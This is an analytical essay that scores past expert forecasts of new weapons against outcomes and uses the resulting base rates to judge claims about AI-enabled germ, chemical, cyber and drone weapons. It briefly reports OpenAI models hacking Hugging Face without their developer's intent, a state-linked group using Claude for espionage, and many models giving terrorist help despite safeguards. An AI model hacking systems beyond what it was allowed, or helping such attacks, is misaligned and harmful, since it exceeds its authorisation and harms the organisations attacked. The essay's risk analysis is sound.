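| Hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
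| Gas raids that devastate cities (1920s and 1930s) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germ weapons (Rosebury and Kabat, 1942) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Drugs that disable a country (Fetizon and Magat, 1968) | No? | No? | No | No |
| Synthetic germs and ethnic weapons (MacArthur, 1969; Larson, 1970) | No? | No | No | No |
| Beam that shoots down aircraft (Tesla, 1934) | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Particle beam against missiles (Keegan, 1977) | No? | No | No | No |
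| Lasers against missiles (Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983) | Yes? | No? | No | No |
| Hurricanes and earthquakes on demand (MacDonald, 1968) | No | No | No | No |
| Battlefield rainmaking (MacDonald, 1968) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Radioactive dust (Compton, 1941) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cobalt bomb (Szilard, 1950) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hafnium bomb (DARPA, early 2000s) | No | No | No | No |
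| Robots that find and attack targets (Thring, 1968; DARPA, 1983) | Yes | Yes? | No? | No |
| Automated battlefield (Westmoreland, 1969) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Precise conventional weapons (Ogarkov, 1984) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |

Most of the question marks in the last column come from a lack of evidence. Hydrogen bombs are as powerful as the advisers expected, but nobody has used one in war. Nobody could measure the extra rain over Laos, and no country has tried germ weapons on a large scale since Japan did. Ogarkov was right only if he meant that precise weapons could do some of the jobs planners had given to nuclear ones.

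The row for Tesla's beam is generous, since he wanted to fire particles and armed forces now use lasers. How far armed forces have fielded lasers is also uncertain. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, published in spring 2026, states that no country had documented a laser kill in battle, although Israel had already reported several dozen. In *Magic Bullet?*, Chapple describes lasers as deployed with some armed forces, with significant caveats. But Zomer found that Israel's largest laser was still out of operation in August 2026, so the third step gets a question mark.

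### The base rate and its margin

With so few cases, the raw share can be misleading. If none of the eighteen weapons had had its forecast effect, the raw share would be 0%, which would wrongly suggest that the next one could not succeed. A standard correction is to estimate the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k of n forecasts came true. This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and it follows from assuming at the outset that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. For the last step, where 3 of 18 forecasts came true, the estimate is (3 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 20%.

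The margin matters more than the correction. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found the usual textbook formula for the margin unreliable and recommended the Wilson interval as one of two alternatives for small samples. For a share p, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% range. The last two columns of the next table recount the shares with every doubtful score changed to a no, then with every doubtful score changed to a yes.

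| Step | Passed | Share | Estimate | 95% range | Doubtful scores all no | Doubtful scores all yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 13 of 18 | 72% | 70% | 49% to 88% | 67% | 89% |
| Built | 11 of 18 | 61% | 60% | 39% to 80% | 56% | 72% |
| Fielded | 9 of 18 | 50% | 50% | 29% to 71% | 44% | 56% |
| Effect as forecast | 3 of 18 | 17% | 20% | 6% to 39% | 6% | 33% |

The range for fielding extends 21 percentage points either way. Some published rates are just as uncertain. Kott and Perconti compare their own result with a study in which 13 of 18 thirty-year predictions about mental health care proved right. That rate, 72%, has a range of 49% to 88%, the same as the first row of the table.

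These ranges account only for chance, and the way the cases were chosen is probably a bigger problem. Aird argues in *Failures in technology forecasting* that cases someone sought out are weak evidence of how often forecasts come true. The eighteen cases here are between a hand-picked set and a random sample, since they include ordinary forecasts as well as famous ones.

The percentages also depend on the choice of rows. MacDonald alone described six large schemes for environmental war. If each had its own row, the total would be 23 rows, with 39% fielded and 13% having the forecast effect, both lower than the shares given here.

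Most of the failures came at the first and last steps. Five weapons failed because nobody showed that they were possible. Of the 13 that were possible, somebody built 11, and armed forces fielded nine of those. Six of the nine fell short of their forecast effect. The experts were usually right that a workable weapon would get built, but they were much less reliable about what it would do.

The 50% estimate for fielding, however, makes the experts in the table look more accurate than they were, because six of the nine fielded weapons already existed in some form when they wrote. Bombers and gas had been used in the First World War, Japan had used germ weapons, American crews were secretly seeding clouds, and sensors and guided bombs were in service. Of the 12 weapons that did not yet exist, armed forces fielded three, and two had the forecast effect. Counting only these 12 lowers the estimate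 for fielding from 50% to 29%, with a range of 9% to 53% for the raw share. The estimate for the forecast effect rises from 20% to 21%.

Some of the false alarms may have helped to prevent what they predicted. Thangam suggests that the horror of a dire prediction can have this effect, and that this may be the prediction's greatest value. Such warnings could explain at most four of the nine weapons that nobody fielded, if the first column is right, because the other five failed on physical grounds. Of those four, radioactive dust and the cobalt bomb had little military use anyway, and the lasers and robots had technical problems.

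### The 1968 book as a check

Nigel Calder's *Unless Peace Comes* is a useful check because its contents were fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. Five contributors made forecasts of weapons or warfare that could be scored, and two of them (40%) were right. The formula gives 43%, with a 95% range of 12% to 77%, which is too wide to contradict the larger count.

Those two chapters, by Beaufre and Wheeler, have no rows among the eighteen because neither forecast a particular new weapon. The other three chapters were about new weapons, and none of the weapons had the effect described. The formula gives 20% for no successes in three, the same as for the eighteen, but the match is partly a coincidence, and the eighteen include these three.

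When the book came out, Kirkus Reviews described some of its essays as projecting "the destructive means already at hand", including nuclear explosives, missiles and naval weapons. Most of the unscored chapters cover those subjects. Scoring them might well raise the book's hit rate, since existing weapons are easier to forecast than ones nobody has built, but it would add little to the evidence on new weapons.

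### The misses

| Weapon | Experts who dismissed or overlooked it |
|---|---|
| Submarines against merchant ships | Most of the admirals who commented in 1914 |
| Atomic bomb | Rutherford in 1933, Leahy in 1945 |
| Germ weapons | Fox in 1933 |
| Nerve agents | British and American intelligence, until 1945 |
| Long-range missile | Bush in 1945 |
| Small drones | The authors of STAR21 in 1992 |

Other experts did foresee some of these. Fisher warned about submarines, Szilard about a chain reaction, and some forecasters of the 1990s expected palm-sized drones. In those cases, a government's difficulty was knowing which expert to believe. But hardly anyone outside Germany foresaw nerve agents.

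Kott and Perconti consider failing to forecast a technology as serious as making a false forecast, because a country may face that technology unprepared. But a list of misses isn't enough to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many weapons should be on it.

### What separated arrivals from false alarms

Six features might have helped someone tell the two apart at the time.

| Feature | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
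|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers had confirmed the physical effect | Atomic and hydrogen bombs had this. The hafnium bomb, Keegan's beam and steered hurricanes did not. | The cobalt bomb, radioactive dust and disabling drugs had it but were never fielded. Tesla's beam lacked it, and lasers arrived. |
| A calculation closed the gap to a working weapon | It did for the atomic bomb. For lasers against missiles the gap stayed enormous. | The hydrogen bomb's first design failed on paper. Szilard's sums for the cobalt bomb worked, and nobody built it. |
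| It was mainly information technology | Sensors and precise weapons arrived. | Robots came decades late. The atomic and hydrogen bombs were physical and came on time. |
| Armed forces had a use for it | Atomic bombs and precise weapons were useful. Cobalt and radioactive dust added little. | Rainmaking was fielded despite its slight value. The Pentagon wanted the hafnium bomb and never got it. |
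| The enemy had easy countermeasures | Masks worked against gas, and decoys against sensors. The atomic bomb had no good answer. | Rainmaking disappointed without any countermeasure. |
| The forecaster gained from the claim | Missile-defence officials had a programme to protect. The hydrogen bomb's advisers opposed the weapon they called feasible. | Physicists gained a huge programme from the atomic bomb and were right. Szilard gained nothing from his cobalt warning. |

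A confirmed effect is the most useful of the six factors for ruling out weapons that lack it. Twelve of the eighteen weapons had one when the experts made their forecasts, and armed forces fielded eight of those. The six without one were the made-to-order germs, Tesla's beam, Keegan's beam, hurricanes and earthquakes, the hafnium bomb, and robots, which depended on machines that could recognise objects. Of these, only Tesla's beam reached the field, some ninety years late and in a different form. But having a confirmed effect is much weaker evidence that a weapon will succeed, since only three of the twelve had the effect the experts forecast.

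The electromagnetic rail gun uses magnetic fields instead of explosives to fire a projectile, and in American tests projectiles flew at more than five times the speed of sound. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the US Navy still cancelled it in 2021, after spending about $500 million over 15 years. By then, nobody had turned the test gun into one that a crew could rely on. The heat wore out the barrels, the gun fired slowly, and ships had too little electricity to spare.

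Calculations worked better for rejecting a weapon than for predicting success. Watson-Watt's calculation about the radio death ray and the physicists' 1987 figures have both held up. Frisch and Peierls were right that the atomic bomb was feasible although they had the critical mass wrong, so a conclusion can be right despite a large error in the calculation if the margin is wide enough. The British Air Staff's calculation about bombing failed because it also depended on predicting how people would behave under attack.

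Once a weapon is possible, its military usefulness matters most. The American Airborne Laser, a powerful laser aboard a converted Boeing 747, was meant to destroy ballistic missiles soon after launch. A former air force secretary thought it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, pointed out that it would take a fleet of 747s circling inside enemy airspace, a problem he could see without knowing much about lasers. The programme ended in 2011.

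Countermeasures help explain why so many fielded weapons disappointed. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* uses the term "fallacy of the last move" for the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the enemy will not respond. Russia's hypersonic missiles are very fast and can manoeuvre, but Ukrainian forces have intercepted many of those fired at Ukraine, and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

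An enemy can also respond by copying. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that each carried several warheads for separate targets, and officials expected the lead to last a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads. The weapon worked as designed, but the advantage disappeared and both countries became more vulnerable to a first strike. A forecaster who asked only whether the enemy could block the weapon would have missed the loss of the advantage.

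The evidence on information technology comes mainly from other studies, because only three of the eighteen weapons clearly belong in that group. Kott and Perconti found that information forecasts did better than physical ones even when they raised the pass mark to count only forecasts scored above one half. 84% of information forecasts and 63% of physical ones then passed, a gap that chance would produce about once in 29 tries. They call the reasons for the difference "far from obvious". It is also hard to separate information technologies from physical ones. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* classes the US Army's cancelled Future Combat System as physical, though the system's main idea was to link vehicles and sensors in a network.

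A forecaster's motives are the hardest feature to use in telling accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. In 1966 Stanley Resor, the US Army's civilian head, told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved" in a planned missile defence. The United States eventually opened only one site, which it ran for a few months in 1975 and then closed because of high costs and doubts about its effectiveness. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, James Abrahamson, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative, was just as confident and said that almost anything was technically possible once people decided to do it. The programme spent tens of billions of dollars without deploying a weapon.

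Officials may exaggerate deliberately to protect a budget, or they may believe what they say, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Most people who know enough to forecast a weapon also have some stake in it, so ignoring them all would have meant ignoring the physicists who were right about the atomic bomb. It seems better to ask for independent tests when a forecaster has a stake.

### Updating from the base rate

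Readers can use odds to combine a base rate with one of these features. Suppose an expert forecasts a weapon that nobody has built, and two independent laboratories have confirmed the physical effect behind it.

The starting estimate for the forecast effect is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). These odds are then multiplied by how many times more common a confirmed effect is among successes than among failures. All three successes had a confirmed effect, as did nine of the 15 failures (60%), which gives a multiplier of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Among the 12 weapons that did not yet exist, both successes and four of the ten failures had one, which gives 2.5. A multiplier of 2 is a reasonable judgement between the two, but there are too few successes for it to be more than that.

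The new odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability is 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or about 33%. A multiplier of 1.5 would give 27%, and one of 3 would give 43%. The uncertainty in the base rate matters even more. It ranges from 6% to 39%, so a multiplier of 2 gives a probability between about 11% and 56%.

The multiplier is small because most of the weapons in the count, including many of the failures, already had a confirmed effect. A promising calculation usually depends on that same effect, so multiplying again by a full factor for the calculation would count the evidence twice.

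If good laboratories had looked for the effect and failed to find it, the odds should fall much further than they rose. All three successes had a confirmed effect, so the multiplier can't be calculated from the count and has to be a judgement. A multiplier of one fifth would cut the odds to 0.05 and the probability to about 5%.

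## Claims that AI will bring new weapons

Forecasts that AI will help more people to make germ or chemical weapons, or to attack computers on a larger scale, are about weapons that already exist. They resemble the old forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb. Other forecasts are about inventions, from lethal drones the size of insects to a "wonder weapon" that would give one country a sudden and decisive advantage. These have more in common with the forecasts about Tesla's beam and the steered hurricane.

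### Help with germ and chemical weapons

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he warned that AGI might become a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts, step by step, how to develop dangerous weapons. He added that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it.

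Researchers call this kind of help uplift, meaning how much more harm a person could cause with an AI system than without it. In *Revolution or Evolution*, a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, Bajema and Zarka (2025) distinguish uplift for beginners from "raising the ceiling", or helping experts do more than they could before. Some tests of uplift grade what a model tells people, others measure what people manage to do with it, and the results differ a good deal.

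At the United Nations in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of technology, launched a test of AI models' answers. In the pilot, its staff graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 leading models to requests covering 152 kinds of terrorist misuse. Almost a third gave meaningful help beyond what a person could find in ordinary public sources, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. But the requests covered terrorism in general, so the figure does not measure help with germ or chemical weapons in particular, and nobody tried to act on the answers.

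Trials in which beginners work at a computer have mostly found that AI helps them. They tend to be small. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial published in 2026, ten people without scientific training answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific backgrounds worked on coding tasks. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

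*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of beginners doing complex biology by hand in a real laboratory. Access to language models did not raise the share of people who completed the main sequence of tasks, though it seemed to help participants start tasks and get further. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

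Few people in either group finished, so the trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. In an invented example, three of 75 people finish without AI and six of 75 finish with it. The success rate is twice as high with AI, but a gap of three people could easily be luck. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those available in December 2026 are much stronger.

Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, test their own models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could substantially help people with basic scientific training to build a weapon, and the higher one if it could help experts to develop new threats. In 2025 both companies began to release some models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that those models had reached the lower threshold. Neither company had shown that a beginner could build a weapon with its model.

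Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make a bomb. His case is a good reason not to assume that amateurs always fail, but people know about him because he succeeded, and he built a conventional bomb, not a germ weapon. Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists tried to make germ weapons and failed.

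AI may help experts more. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced 16 new viruses that an AI program had designed. The viruses are not dangerous to people, and doctors might use them against bacteria that cause disease. Donald MacArthur's 1969 forecast of a germ unknown in nature has therefore partly come true, 47 years after the latest date he gave, though nobody is known to have made the weapon he had in mind.

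New designs may matter less for chemical weapons. In 2022 researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that their AI had generated thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. But armies always had plenty of candidates, and most of the substances that chemists screened for them never became weapons. Someone would still have to test which of the new compounds are stable, practical and better than the old ones.

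*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 3% or 14%, respectively. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so most could judge the practical obstacles as well as the threat.

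The higher figure may already apply. In June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that some systems outperformed virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. But a top team is a higher standard than one virologist, and answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Even at 1.5% a year, the chance of such an epidemic in the next ten years is about one in seven, so a decade without one would not show that the experts were wrong.

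States took germ and chemical weapons through the first three steps of arrival decades ago. The forecast is that AI will enable people who could not otherwise make these weapons to do so. No case of this is publicly known, so the forecast has not passed the second step. It may have passed the first, depending on how much of the difficulty of making the weapons comes from a lack of information and how much from a lack of skill.

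### The alarm after 2001

American officials have overestimated terrorists' weapons before. The attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised the Bush administration, and the anthrax letters that followed made it seem that terrorists already had germ weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. The CIA learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of a bomb. Bin Laden told the scientist he had material for a nuclear weapon, which was almost certainly untrue.

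Officials treated a sketch and a boast as evidence that al-Qaeda might soon have a weapon, when they were only evidence that it wanted one. Aum's failures should have made officials more doubtful. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because officials feared that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda. Saddam had no such weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

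Today's warnings come mainly from people who build AI rather than from politicians. The builders know what their models can do, which is a reason to take their warnings more seriously, though not a very strong one. The managers of the Strategic Defense Initiative also knew their technology, and AI executives have no special insight into whether a terrorist group wants a germ weapon or could handle one.

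A better reason to think that this time may differ is that Aum and Islamic State had money and recruits, and failed largely because they lacked the expertise to turn them into effective weapons. If AI can supply that expertise, their failures are a poor guide to what a similar group could do next. Terrorists have begun to use AI. In interviews published in July 2026, former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram described using it to plan attacks, though none of this involved chemical or germ weapons. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths.

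Those deaths average a little over two per case. So far AI seems to be helping people with familiar kinds of violence, which fits the history of terrorist groups. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought analysts overestimate how inventive such groups are.

### Cyberattacks run by AI

AI-driven cyberattacks have progressed further. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a few of them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, although OpenAI had not intended this. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

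The same article describes a letter whose signatories predicted that AI-run attacks would become more frequent and more complicated "in the months ahead". The forecast's short horizon is a strength, but even a small increase would make it true.

AI-run attacks have therefore passed the first two steps, and the third as well if a state's hackers count as an armed force. How much effect they have is a separate question. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, meaning able to produce broad and lasting effects on another state, but that attackers have nearly always used them for limited, tactical purposes. These attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, struggled with complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

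Michael Sulmeyer expects AI mainly to relieve the shortage of experts, and thinks this will greatly expand what cyberattacks can do. His argument is better than most forecasts of cyberwar because he explains why the earlier ones failed and which obstacle has changed. But attackers may well still find it hard to predict the effects of an attack. With unlimited programmers, they could find more flaws in the software of an enemy's power grid, but they could hardly rehearse the attack on the real grid. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws.

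### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Researchers at both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses do not affect America's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

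AI had already produced smaller results of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two in July. One significantly weakened the signature scheme HAWK, and the other was a new way to attack a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Unlike the December discoveries, neither affected any system in use.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quickly confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and said there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner, so its judgement may not be fully independent. American agencies said much the same about the threat, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National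 Security Agency also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum codes.

Nobody has publicly used these weaknesses to break into a real system, so they have passed the first step towards becoming a weapon and possibly, in secret, the second. Post-quantum codes, which protect against them, already existed when the companies found them. Whitehouse said that these codes already protect about 70% of British internet traffic, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems by the middle of 2027. Organisations that take longer will stay exposed until they switch, and switching won't protect messages that an enemy has already copied and might be able to read later if the weaknesses prove usable.

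The discoveries resemble fission in 1939 more than the hafnium experiment, because other people could check the effect almost at once. Unlike fission, they became a serious concern without anyone needing uranium, a factory or a test site.

### A sudden "wonder weapon"

Mitre's testimony also contains the boldest military claim. He told the senators that AGI might allow a decisive wonder weapon to emerge suddenly, and that whoever had it first might upset the military balance. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that finds and exploits flaws so well that it completely disables the enemy's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack.

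The example is narrower than the name suggests, because a country that could no longer launch a cyberattack would still have its aircraft, submarines and nuclear missiles. Mitre says only that AGI might do this if it arrives, and gives no date. That is a reasonable way to tell a government what to plan for, but no outcome could prove it wrong as a forecast.

The idea resembles Douhet's knock-out blow, and it depends on nearly complete success. Suppose an enemy could reply through any of 20 separate networks, and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 99% chance for each, it is about 82%, which still leaves nearly a one in five chance of a reply. But if the networks shared the same software, a single flaw might open all of them, and the attacker's odds would be much better. An attacker would need to know whether the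 networks were separate in this sense before starting a war.

Marshal Ogarkov thought that enough nuclear missiles would always survive a first strike for a devastating reply. Nobody has shown that AI changes this, or that a perfect cyber strike is possible, so the claim that AI will bring a wonder weapon remains unproven. Another reason for doubt comes from Mitre himself, who says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more than being first to a breakthrough.

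### Insect-sized drones and atomically precise manufacturing

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to speed up technology so much that new weapons of mass destruction could arrive within years instead of generations. They discuss new germ weapons, much larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of tiny drones.

They point out that engineers can already build winged drones the size of a bumblebee. A lethal one might be the size of a large beetle, and they calculate that one for every person on earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Their calculation is about right. At ten cubic centimetres each, eight billion drones would take up 80,000 cubic metres, the volume of a hangar 100 metres long, 80 metres wide and 10 metres high.

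This shows that storage would not be a problem, but not that the drones could find and reach eight billion people, most of them far from the hangar and many indoors. Szilard's assumption that cobalt dust would settle evenly had a similar weakness. A beetle-sized drone has room for only a tiny battery, so somebody would have to carry it most of the way.

Insect-sized flying machines exist, but no armed force is publicly known to have built a lethal, autonomous swarm of them, so the forecast has only partly passed the first step. Larger drones have progressed much further in Ukraine, and armies have answered them with jamming, guns and lasers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think attacking with a swarm is much cheaper than defending against one. They may be right for now, but Douhet said the same about bombers, and radar weakened that claim within 15 years.

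Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding molecules into exact positions. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the goal as a kind of 3D printer that could assemble almost any stable structure, including medicines, computer chips and weapons. They argue that at least some forms of the technology must be possible because living cells already use molecular machines to make proteins from instructions in DNA.

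An example from nature is good evidence, but people can easily stretch it too far. Birds showed that heavy things could fly, and people went on to build aeroplanes. Nobody has made a weapon out of hurricanes, even though they can wreck a city, because nobody could control them. Cells make a limited range of molecules, in water, after billions of years of evolution. A machine that makes almost anything on request, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in 1986, would have to do much more. Forty years later nobody has built one, so the idea has passed the first step only in the limited form that cells use.

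### How the claims compare with past forecasts

| Claim | Furthest step by December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Germ or chemical weapons for non-experts | Perhaps the first | Proof that AI can make up for a lack of laboratory skill |
| AI-run cyberattack | Third | Broad, lasting effects on another state |
| Attacks on cryptography now in use | First | Any public use of the weaknesses |
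| Wonder weapon | None | Evidence that a perfect first strike is possible |
| Swarms of insect-sized lethal drones | First, in part | Range, aim and a working weapon |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | First, in living cells | A general-purpose machine |

Claims about information technologies have come closer to coming true than claims about physical ones. Kott and Perconti found the same divide in the forecasts they scored. Software is quick to test and costs almost nothing to copy, so a useful attack can spread as soon as somebody has written it, while a drone or a germ has to work in the physical world every time.

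Germ weapons fall on both sides of this divide, which may be why experts disagree so much about them. Bajema and Zarka split the work on a weapon into five stages: research, acquiring materials, production, turning the product into a weapon, and delivery. For germ weapons, they think AI helps most with research and much less with turning the product into a weapon, partly because models have little data on that stage to learn from.

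The most important cyber weapon may still be one that is on nobody's list, as the World Wide Web was missing from STAR21.

Several parties have independently confirmed that AI can find serious flaws in software and cryptography. There is nothing to confirm yet for the claim that AI will produce a wonder weapon. The best laboratory trial bearing on the claim that AI could help beginners make germ weapons was inconclusive.

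Bajema and Zarka complain that most writing on AI and biological weapons covers what people could do and neglects whether they would want to. A terrorist group can usually kill more people, more reliably, with guns or explosives. States have better laboratories and could gain more from AI, but Bajema and Zarka think states are moving away from large battlefield uses of biological weapons towards covert attacks on a few people. If so, forecasters who look only for mass destruction may be looking for the wrong kind of attack.

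Nearly everyone involved in this debate has some stake in it. AI companies may want to look powerful or responsible, and a US defence agency that works against weapons of mass destruction paid for Bajema and Zarka's study. The study's fairly reassuring conclusion counts slightly in its favour, because an agency seeking a bigger budget would prefer a more alarming one.

### Does faster research make the record useless?

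The most serious objection to using the record at all is that every case behind the base rate comes from a time when people did the research. If AI can do it much faster, a weapon that once needed fifty years might need five, and the base rate would understate the future risk.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. Each year, running a model of a given ability takes roughly a tenth as much computing power as the year before, and about 2.5 times as much computing power is available. AI effort starts from a low level, but they expect it to match human effort within two decades and perhaps within one. After that, total research effort would grow at roughly AI's rate.

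They estimate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their cautious scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten million times over the decade. They conclude that a century of progress in ten years is more likely than not.

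The December discoveries in cryptography fit this argument well because they came from reasoning that needed no laboratory, but physical weapons are different. According to Bajema and Zarka, the experts they surveyed broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It can speed up design, but it cannot produce uranium for a bomb or supply the hands-on skill to assemble one, and a simulation does not prove that a weapon will work. Many of the experts told them that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't use the answers.

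MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so a standstill in medicine would not prevent a huge advance in mathematics and computing. They also think AI could choose experiments far better, replace some with simulations, and eventually run others with robots.

The point about averages is sound for technology as a whole but does not help much with a particular weapon, which needs all its parts. Suppose a weapon takes ten years, four for design and six for building and testing. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, the project still takes just over six years. If design had been nine of the ten years, the project would take just over one. The allowance for slow experiments has a similar problem, because it assumes that more thinking can overcome the delays, which is true of only some of them.

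MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history running ten times faster, with about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls needed only a short memorandum to argue that a bomb was feasible, but producing one then took five years and enormous factories. Faster physicists would have saved some of that time, but far less than nine tenths of it unless the factories had also been built ten times faster.

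The eighteen weapons in the earlier count give a rough idea of how much the base rate could rise with better research. Armed forces fielded nine of them, or 50%. Of the nine failures, lasers against missiles and robots that find their own targets had mainly technical problems, and solving those would raise the share to 11 of 18, or 61%. Drugs that disable a country and made-to-order germs might also have worked with much better biology, which would raise it to 13 of 18, or 72%. The other five would probably have failed anyway. More research would not have given generals a good use for radioactive dust or the cobalt bomb, and if hafnium's energy cannot be triggered, faster research would only have shown that sooner.

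The share that had the forecast effect might rise less, because an enemy would have AI as well. Most of the fielded weapons that disappointed did so when people adapted, fought on or found countermeasures. Faster research speeds up countermeasures too, though perhaps not evenly, and a defender who falls a few months behind could be in more trouble than one who did in 1940.

Faster research can be dangerous even if the base rate stays the same. Experts forecast the eighteen weapons over about eighty years. If research and everything else moved ten times faster, they would forecast a similar number in about eight years, and armed forces would field about one new kind of weapon a year. Governments would have far less time to respond to each. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an accelerated history in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

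MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to replace both researchers and the people who do physical work in laboratories and factories. Bajema and Zarka, who looked only five to ten years ahead, do not think this has happened yet, but they accept that robots able to do skilled physical work, or AI that advances science on its own, would weaken the barriers they describe. If AI can reason but still needs people to build and test things, the old base rate should remain a fair guide to physical weapons, though not to attacks on software. The base rate will become much less reliable if robots take over that work too.
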